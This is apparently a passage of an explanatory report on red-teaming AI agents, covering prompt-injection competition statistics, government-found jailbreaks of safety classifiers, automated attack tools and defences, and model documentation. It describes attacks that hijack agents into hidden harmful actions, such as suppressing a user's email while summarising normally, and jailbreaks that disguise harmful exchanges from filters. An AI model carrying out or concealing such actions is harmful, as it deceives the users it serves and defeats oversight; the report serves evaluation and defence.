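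Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Some targets are harder than others. Suppose that one invoice design in a hundred works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.5%, but a fraudster who picks one design at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because repeating a design that never works doesn't help. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives benchmark results that fit this pattern. Single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

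Attackers also learn, so their later attempts are better. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, the swarm broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, it would have broken about 26 by then. With 100 scenarios the gap is only suggestive, but we would expect it from agents that share notes. The formula gives a rough warning about repeated attacks, but a team that needs to know how a system withstands 100 attempts should make 100 attempts and report the result.

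### What does a clean result show?

If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no successes, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

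Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs about a system. After 520 prompts with no failures, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% are about 14 times higher than before the test. The same result raises the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3. A test of ordinary size can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, also notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the attack. If an attack would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. If it would break 85% of sound systems instead of 10%, the factor is 1.5.

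Fernando Irarrázaval publicly challenged people to email his AI assistant and make it leak a secret. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below 0.05%. However, that assumes the attempts were independent, and many of the emails probably tried the same few ideas. The result is encouraging for that assistant and that secret, against attackers like those who took part.

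DeepMind's experiment shows how badly the rule can mislead when attackers are weak. The swarm running on Gemini 3.6 Flash made 15,000 queries against Gemini 4 Argon without a success, which would imply a success rate below 0.02%. The stronger swarm then broke 13 of the same 100 scenarios. The insurer's 200 clean resubmissions are similarly limited, because they imply a ceiling of about 1.5% only for that invoice.

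### The 2025 agent challenge

Public competitions bring in more people, with more varied ideas, than any company could hire for one exercise. Gray Swan, which also sells AI red-teaming, ran a large one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at every type of task at least once.

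Participants could attack directly or indirectly, and the paper gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The difference was largest when the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. This is a concern for the claims assistant, which constantly reads invoices from strangers, any of which could carry an indirect attack. Participants chose which attacks to try and where, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

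The published figures from this challenge also show how a success rate depends on its denominator. Gray Swan's (2025) first summary gave totals of 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which works out to 3.4%. Another Gray Swan article gives rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. The paper's overall average is 12.7%, too high to be an average of those rates. It divides successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts.

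AI judges made the first decision on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts from the institute. Participants had a reason to appeal when the AI judges missed a successful attack but not when they recorded a false success, so appeals would have corrected mostly the first kind of error. The organisers used a stricter AI judge when they later selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark. On that set, a single query broke a model's rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks, and with ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on some model.

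### The 2026 indirect-injection competition

Gray Swan's next large competition tested only indirect injection and added a requirement that the user must not notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts, 13 models and 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Participants found 8,648 successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. (These rates leave out a trial round with four of the scenarios.)

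In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack counts as successful only if the user receives a summary that looks normal. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because most users see only an agent's final answer and few will read a long log of its actions.

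Two kinds of judge checked whether attacks succeeded. The tool judge was ordinary software that compared the agent's actions with the harmful action named in the scenario. The prompt judge was an AI model that scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and every score had to exceed 7. Most scenarios used both judges, but seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. The organisers took the threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

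The concealment rule lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of these also passed the prompt judge. The figures imply that Opus 4.5 did so in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. An insurer that pays a false claim loses the money whether or not the assistant's letter mentions the payment, so the rate of harmful actions would be more relevant to its payment function.

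An attempt in this competition was a chat, a single run of one attack against one model. Participants could see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of 271,588 chats. The organisers divided successes by chats, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. The 3.2% rate covers every attempt, including those the participant knew had failed.

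They also removed duplicates, since one person could otherwise raise a model's rate by resubmitting the same successful text. Their software calculated a hash, a short code derived from the text, and deleted submissions with repeated codes for the same model and scenario. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so near-copies stayed in. The organisers later found that one participant had used the same template in 63 successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models. A deployer estimating how many attacks would get through might count all 63, while an engineer looking for weaknesses to fix would count the template once.

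#### Is it an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to discover or guess this. The organisers also asked providers to turn off any extra filters in front of the models.

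This is a good reason not to read 8.5% as the share of real attacks that succeed, but a weaker reason to treat it as an upper limit. Participants had only one place to put their text and could not continue the attack over several turns, and the concealment rule excluded harm that a user might notice. The average also includes beginners and early experiments, whereas a determined criminal will keep using the attack that works. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, yet participants found at least one that worked in 13 of 37 scenarios. DeepMind's swarm has since achieved much higher success rates on newer models, although that test counted any success within 150 queries and did not require concealment.

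Most models faced more than 10,000 attempts, so chance has little effect on the larger differences in the ranking. Participants saw randomly assigned names instead of the models' real names, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, which makes it less likely that uneven effort skewed the ranking. This is reassuring because Anthropic proposed the competition and also makes the model that did best. One weakness is that the organisers evaluated each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model.

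The United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says this kind of test can help an organisation choose a model, because models differed sharply and more capable ones were not uniformly safer.

### Why the two competitions do not show a trend

The figure for indirect attacks fell from 27.1% in 2025 to 3.2% in 2026, but almost everything about the measurement also changed, so the drop doesn't show that agents became eight times safer.

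| | 2025 challenge | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models and scenarios | 22 and 44 | 13 and 41 |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Success | The agent breaks its rules | The agent does harm and, in most scenarios, conceals it |
| Rate divides by | User sessions | Chats |
| Main results | 5.7% direct, 27.1% indirect | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

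Comparing results over time requires the same attacks and the same judges. The 2026 organisers did this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on their 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This is better evidence of progress, but it slightly favours the newer model because some of the attacks came from people who had been attacking the older one.

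Later results continue the trend. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition. On a separate benchmark, Schneier gives an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. However, providers receive the attacks that participants used on their models and can train against them, so good results on old attacks do not guarantee good results on new ones. DeepMind's strongest swarm still broke Gemini 4 Argon, one of the recent models, in 34 of 100 scenarios. The newer models seem harder to attack by known methods, but the evidence does not show how much harder they are to attack with new ones.

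Competition rules also change. In another challenge, Gray Swan let participants see the system's instructions, its reasoning and the judges' criteria, but required each attack to work in several test cases. About 7% of submissions succeeded. The extra information should raise the success rate and the stricter rule should lower it, so the 7% can't be compared with the rates from either earlier competition.

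### What should a results table show?

A useful table gives the counts behind each percentage and the uncertainty around it. It also reports how well the system does its normal work, because an assistant that refuses every claim would have an attack success rate of zero. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* does this for several models. In one test, Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed the planted message in only 1.2% of episodes, but it completed just 61% of ordinary tasks even without an attack, and the report warns that the low rate partly reflects a failure to act at all. Reflection also ran each model with and without a short instruction to ignore orders in retrieved material. The instruction cut the attack success rate for Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1% and left its performance on ordinary tasks unchanged.

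The insurer's report could present its results as follows, with invented figures used here. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals or, where no events were observed, the upper limit from the rule of three.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain email request: wrongful payment | 0 of 40 (up to about 7%) | 0 of 40 (up to about 7%) |
| Hidden text: model approves the claim | 6 of 40 (7% to 29%) | 31 of 200 (11% to 21%) |
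| Hidden text: wrongful payment | 6 of 40 (7% to 29%) | 0 of 200 (up to 1.5%) |
| Honest invoice with two repairs: wrongful payment | 3 of 40 (3% to 20%) | 0 of 40 (up to about 7%) |
| Genuine past claims: wrongly rejected | 0 of 100 (up to 3%) | 0 of 100 (up to 3%), after a first version rejected 4 |

The separate rows for the model's decision and the payment show that the model is about as easy to deceive as before. If a programmer later removes the new check in the payment function, the insurer should expect wrongful payments to resume at about the old rate. The rows for plain requests and double repairs show that 40 attempts without a failure are too few to rule out a fairly common fault, so a manager might ask for more tests.

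The notes under the table should include enough detail for another team to repeat the test. This includes the versions of the model and its instructions, the dates, what the attackers could see in each week, and who checked the records. Success should be defined as money arriving in the test account. The notes should also make clear that the 200 attempts after the repair used one invoice repeatedly, and list the dozen variants separately. Any success rate quoted from the provider's model card should be labeled as covering the model alone.

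## Does red-teaming make a system safer?

The insurer's results table shows an improvement on a test copy. Customers are safer only if the exercise found faults that matter, someone repaired them properly, and the repairs hold against people who try something new. Fewer claims should then go wrong. There is good evidence that exercises find serious faults, but there is less evidence for each later step and almost none on whether incidents fall.

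### Do exercises find serious faults?

Over six months, the chip maker NVIDIA had its AI red team assess a range of agents, from simple coding tools to digital assistants that never switch off. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that when an agent proved exploitable, the testers usually found the same weaknesses, whatever framework its developers had used:

- people with no business using the agent could give it orders
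- its tools could run any code, so anyone who influenced its output could run code too
- nothing restricted which outside addresses it could contact
- passwords and access keys lay in plain text where it could read them

These faults are serious but familiar. Missing access control was the most common. Several agents had individual employees' credentials yet accepted instructions from anyone on the internal network, and the testers could often collect those credentials and use them elsewhere. An ordinary security review with a short checklist might have caught much of this for less money. NVIDIA does not give the number of agents or the share that were exploitable, and the products it recommends include its own sandbox, a confined environment for running code.

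Government testers have found less obvious faults in finished products. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses and acts for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two conventional software flaws that the testers at first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

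The UK AI Security Institute examined a different danger, the misuse of OpenAI's models for biological harm. In May 2025 it began looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests, and it filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI also recruited its own testers for biological misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

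Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to spot and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found that certain false annotations in a text could make an early version miss an attack entirely. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them.

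Few deployers could get the access the institutes had. OpenAI gave the UK team versions of its models with some safeguards removed, let the team read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. Anthropic supplied design documents and live classifier scores. The two companies also chose what to publish about their own products, but a few well-described cases are enough to show that exercises can find serious faults. Participants in both of Gray Swan's public competitions broke every model they attacked.

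It is harder to establish how much an exercise misses. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, surveyed 450 security leaders and practitioners, and 78% of security teams reported that purely automated scanners had missed critical faults. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that only 9% were open to fully autonomous testing, 20 points fewer than a year earlier. Cobalt benefits from that result because its business depends on human testers. But the teams could only count the misses they later discovered, so the true number must be higher.

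### Does anyone repair them?

The providers acted quickly on what the governments found. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The reports on biological misuse led to changes in the product's engineering, policy enforcement and classifier training. Anthropic patched the false-annotation weakness, and the universal jailbreak led it to redesign its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of attack.

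Most organisations do much worse. Cobalt's customers had resolved 38.4% of high-risk findings in AI systems, according to its 2026 data, the lowest rate for any kind of system it tests. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%. The previous edition, Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, put the AI rate at 21%, against 69% for serious findings across all its tests. The AI rate has risen by about 17 points in a year but is still about half the rate for APIs. Cobalt describes the backlog as two open findings for each one repaired, although a rate of 38.4% means about 1.6 open findings for each one repaired.

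*AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports data from tests at more than 2,700 organisations. The tests covered every type of system, and only some were of AI. Cobalt's customers chose to pay for testing, so they probably care more about security than the average company, and organisations that never test may fix even fewer of their flaws. An open finding does not always mean neglect, since the customer may have accepted the risk or reduced it in another part of the system.

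Part of the explanation is that testers find faults that are hard to fix. Prompt injection, which has no complete fix, accounted for 37.6% of the AI findings. Other repairs need a new design, retraining or help from a supplier. A provider such as OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it, whereas the insurer would have to ask its provider to change the model and then wait.

The median time to repair a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt considers this a good sign, arguing that in 2025 teams repaired only the easy faults and have since moved on to harder ones. That is plausible, because findings don't count toward the median until they are repaired. But the median could also have risen because teams are falling behind on a growing backlog.

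Managers may not know whether the problems a red team finds have been fixed. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of security leaders believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the work agreed. A board that asks whether the red team's findings are closed should therefore also ask for the retest results.

### Do the repairs hold?

Adaptive attackers, who revise their methods after seeing how a defence responds, have defeated published defences with reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attack tool *PISmith* (2026) succeeded against a small OpenAI model on which every prewritten attack had failed.

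The UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute could not verify the final version. According to OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, as quoted by the security company Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones it learned about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

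OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a cyber jailbreak test that the company designed itself, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain, but other safeguards still have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

Repairs that fail to stop every attack can still make attacks harder. By the end of the 2025 work on biological misuse, the UK AI Security Institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many automatic warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar pattern more widely. The models with the strongest safeguards took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break, with a 40-fold difference in one comparison, but only for certain categories of malicious request.

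#### When a larger haul makes a weaker defence

A repair may also fail because the attacks it was based on were too similar. Developers often run an automated attack tool against a model, collect every attack that works and retrain the model to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that a tool that finds more working attacks produces a better defence.

The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. Two were adaptive and could make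 about 250 attempts at each task. The count below is for whichever attack did best.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second way of retraining. One way, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The other, imitation, trains it to repeat the actions it takes when there is no injection.

| Model and retraining method | Attacks collected by RL-Hammer | Attacks collected by PISmith | Tasks hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Tasks hijacked after PISmith training |
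|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but the test was very small and deliberately hard. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model. The largest gap between the two retrained models was 19 to 11. If the models were equally robust, and the two sets of results are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 15 comparisons. The other three gaps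 were one or two tasks.

The Llama results also provide little evidence about the effect of collecting more attacks, because the two tools collected almost the same number there. The numbers differed clearly only in the Qwen setups, and those results point in opposite directions, although the reversal amounts to a single task. The study is good evidence that a larger number of successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but much weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

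He and colleagues think the tools repeated themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it earns the most reward by reusing it on task after task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of rewordings may therefore teach the model to resist only a few techniques.

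To test this, the researchers built a third tool that sorts successful attacks by technique and earns extra reward for finding a new one. It produced the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. Training on them gave the best defence in all four setups, so a large collection is evidently not harmful in itself, though between one and eight of the 40 tasks still failed. Variety probably explains the improvement, but He and colleagues note that the tools' collections also differed in size and sampling.

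A supplier who advertises thousands of successful attacks should be able to state how many distinct techniques they represent. Human testers can also reuse one technique many times. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, one competitor achieved 63 successes with a single template.

Retraining can also make a model less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model finished only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, so some of its apparent resistance to attacks may come from doing less of everything. The researchers' complete method, PIPETTE, avoided this loss on both small models. It combines their attack tool with training that makes the agent check whether each planned action serves the user's request.

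PIPETTE also worked fairly well against adaptive attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it cut the number of hijacked tasks from 37 of 40 to 4. On a larger Qwen model, it cut the number from 28 to 2, whereas 12 tasks were still hijacked with SecOPD, an earlier trained defence that had stopped nearly all prewritten attacks. However, the attacking software used a model with only four billion parameters and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a stronger attacking model could more than double the success rate, so a determined opponent would probably hijack more than 4 tasks in 40.

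### Do incidents fall?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of incident rates between organisations that red-team their AI systems and similar organisations that do not. The closest thing is a comment about security frameworks by Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (March 2026), he acknowledged that no large, long-running study had compared organisations using technically specific frameworks with those relying on broader governance, and he thought the field was too young for one. Koyejo also co-founded an AI security company, which makes his admission more credible because a favourable study would help its sales.

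Simply comparing organisations that test with those that don't would be misleading. A bank that tests constantly probably runs riskier systems than a firm that never tests, and it is also more likely to notice when something goes wrong, so testing could appear to cause incidents. Incident records are also poor. In Cobalt's survey, about one in five organisations reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year, and Lagonsin reports that another 18% were unsure whether they had.

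Many incidents also happen outside the systems a red team tests. Cobalt attributes 44% of the confirmed AI incidents to employees using AI tools without approval, for example by pasting company data into a public chatbot. Testing the insurer's claims assistant would not prevent these incidents, even if it removed every fault in the assistant.

A fair trial would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of organisations have an incident in a given year and that red-teaming reduces the share to 15%. A trial would need about 900 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If red-teaming halved the rate, about 200 in each group would be enough. A big company with many agents could run a similar trial on its own by choosing at random which agents to red-team first and counting each agent's harmful actions over the following year.

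Koyejo draws an analogy with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. When companies adopted it, this specific, checkable control reduced the risk of a breach in ways that general policy commitments had not. The analogy supports putting controls in place, but it supports red-teaming only indirectly, because an exercise prevents nothing until someone acts on the findings.

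### The charge of security theatre

Without evidence on incidents, we cannot rule out that red-teaming reassures people more than it protects them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied the research literature and six public cases, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, how to carry it out or how to judge its success. They argue that presenting such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to reduce risk.

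Feffer and colleagues make a fairly narrow criticism. They accept that red-teaming may be valuable and that companies may do it effectively in private, but they object to using the vague public version to quiet regulators' concerns. Their six cases, found through reports and news stories, come from the first wave of chatbots and do not include deployers' exercises against agents, which have since become common.

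The cases are still a useful warning. Only half of them led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, and only one led to a full published set of attacks, 38,961 in total. Organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what their expert teams cost. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Later work by He and colleagues found much the same pattern in automated tools.

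Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Some concern the testers' expertise, the blind spots they may share, and whether their resources match those of a real attacker. Others cover how much risk is acceptable, who must make the repair and how anyone will check that it works. The insurer named an owner for its finding and retested. But it didn't decide in advance how many wrongful payments it would tolerate, so it has no agreed way to tell whether the final result is good enough.

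Practitioners reply that red-teaming is worthwhile when it is continuous and leads directly to repairs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes this case for the company's browser agent, which automated attackers probe for working exploits so that engineers can patch them before criminals use them. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, recommends running regression tests automatically after every change, so that experts need to investigate only meaningful differences in the results. She would reserve continuous testing for agents with access to sensitive data or live systems and check the rest periodically.

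*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. They ranked specifications for rigorous red-teaming second among all proposals for cost-effectiveness, though not in the top ten for importance. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

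The ranking partly supports the critics' point, because experts would be unlikely to give such priority to writing specifications if good ones were already in general use. But the charge of theatre does not fit CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, where testers had a defined target, demonstrated a specific harm and prompted a repair the next business day. The charge fits better when an organisation pays for a test and then leaves serious findings unresolved, as Cobalt's customers have done with about three in five of them.

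### Why limits outside the model may last longer

The defence NVIDIA's testers met most often was a written instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. They defeated these defences on multiple systems, in some cases by presenting a harmful action as part of legitimate work. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and a second model can be fooled in much the same way as the first.

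Retraining protects a model better than an instruction does, but the protection depends on which attacks the red team collected, because retraining makes the model less likely to obey text that resembles those attacks. Later training can also undo this protection. Koyejo's lab got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57% by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on chosen examples.

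A limit enforced by ordinary software works without recognising the attack. If an agent has no permission to send money abroad, it can't send any, whatever text prompted it to try. This holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and after the provider changes the model. The limit is also easier to test, because software that applies a fixed rule gives the same result each time.

NVIDIA's experience supports this, with some reservations. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. Restrictions on outside connections slowed the testers and made their attacks less reliable. Even with those connections closed, the testers could often get credentials out through the chat window, because the agent could still read them. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping long-lived secrets out of an agent's reach and issuing short-lived credentials for single tasks. It also warns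 that a list of approved commands gives little protection when one of those commands can run arbitrary code.

External limits can make an agent less useful. He and colleagues tested CaMeL on Qwen3-4B against prewritten attacks. In CaMeL, one model plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, while a second model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted material.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished without an attack |
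|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37% | 58% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 58% | 65% |

CaMeL blocked nearly all the attacks, but the agent could no longer adapt its plan freely to what it read, and it finished fewer tasks. PIPETTE, which relies on retraining, did better on every measure. He and colleagues did not run their adaptive attacks against CaMeL, so their study cannot show which defense would last longer against a persistent attacker. The case for external limits rests mainly on how they work and on the experience of testers such as NVIDIA's.

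A deployer can use both. The new check in the insurer's payment function will still pass a convincing forgery for a covered repair, but the daily cap of 5,000 euros limits the loss. A fault that goes unnoticed from Saturday morning until Monday can cost at most 10,000 euros. A better-trained model might also reduce the number of attempts that reach the payment function.

The limits also need testing, because they are software and can have bugs. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent started from two conventional software flaws. The insurer's red team should try to exceed the daily cap directly, for example by submitting many claims at the same time, to see whether the payment function counts them all before it pays.

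## What should the documentation of a model and its deployment contain?

The documentation should record how the deployment's controls work and how the provider trained and tested the model. A tester trying to get past the insurer's daily payment cap has to know that the cap exists, which software enforces it and who may change it. The programmer who built the cap knows this but may leave. The insurer can't work out the model's training and testing history by examining the model, so it needs the provider to write that down.

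### Who reads the documents, and what must they decide?

An entry is worth writing if it helps a reader make a decision. The insurer has four main readers.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether to rent this model for claims work | Intended and excluded uses, error rates, attack results |
| Engineer | Whether a change, such as a new tool, is safe to release | Exact versions, current permissions, known faults, tests to repeat |
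| Auditor | Whether the insurer did what it claims to have done | Dated results that match the version in use, and who approved them |
| Incident responder | What to switch off, and what will stop working as a result | Permissions, the off switch, the fallback, phone numbers |

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) lists seven kinds of reader for a model card, from software developers to people affected by a model's decisions, but does not include incident responders. That makes sense for a document about a model, because responders mostly need facts about the deployment. But a deployer that files only its provider's documents will lack those facts during an incident, when it has the least time to look for them.

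### The model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections. They wrote two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for Perspective API's model, which scores how toxic an online comment is. Most of the useful entries below are adapted from those two cards, and the useless ones are invented.

| Section | A useful entry | A useless entry |
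|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date, changes since the last version, contact address | "Our newest model" |
| Intended use | Helps human moderators; not for fully automated moderation | "Suitable for many business needs" |
| Factors | Lighting, camera, age, gender and skin type may matter; the test data had no labels for skin type | "Performance may vary" |
| Metrics | False positive and false negative rates at a stated threshold, with 95% confidence intervals | "Over 95% accurate" |
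| Evaluation data | A named test set, the reason for choosing it and any filtering | "Internal tests" |
| Training data | Comments from named forums, which crowdworkers labelled under a stated definition of "toxic" | "Publicly available data" |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and for combinations of groups | One overall average |
| Ethical considerations | Who might be harmed, how badly, and what the developers could not determine | "We take ethics seriously" |
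| Caveats | The artificial test comments cover only a narrow range of language | "Use responsibly" |

A buyer can often rule out an unsuitable model by reading only its intended use. The model card for the smile detector excludes emotion detection, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling. A shop that hoped to measure customer satisfaction would know to look for something else.

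A model card should report the rate of each type of error as well as overall accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 insurance claims are invalid, a model that approves every claim is 95% accurate but catches none of the invalid ones. Approving an invalid claim costs the insurer money, while rejecting a valid one harms the customer. Many models produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which it counts as a yes. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other, so neither error rate means much unless the card also states the threshold.

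Averages can also hide a group for which the model works badly. The smile detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, but this showed up only when the results were broken down by age and gender together. Similarly, the claims assistant's model might do badly on invoices that are both handwritten and in French, even if it handles handwriting and French well separately.

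Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they doubt that any standard format could soon prevent misleading ones. They also recommend outside audits and adversarial testing. One use of the insurer's own red-team results is to check what the provider has published.

### The dataset datasheet

Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data that developers use to train and test models. A deployer that rents a model will rarely see a full datasheet for its training data. Many of the largest commercial suppliers treat that information as a trade secret, according to *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and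 Leiserson, 2026).

But the insurer has its own datasets, including one of 100 past claims that it uses to check whether a new version rejects valid claims. Here is an invented datasheet for that dataset.

| Section | A useful entry | A useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Checks for wrongful rejections; the claims department created it in 2026 | "For AI testing" |
| Composition | 100 claims that staff approved and paid between 2023 and 2025; none handwritten | "Historical claims" |
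| Collection | Random draw from all paid claims under 500 euros | "Exported from the database" |
| Preprocessing | Software removed names; a clerk checked every file; the originals remain in the archive | "Anonymised" |
| Uses | Unsuitable for measuring fraud detection, because it contains no known fraud | "Testing and development" |
| Distribution | Claims software team and red team only, because a medical note can identify someone without a name | "Internal" |
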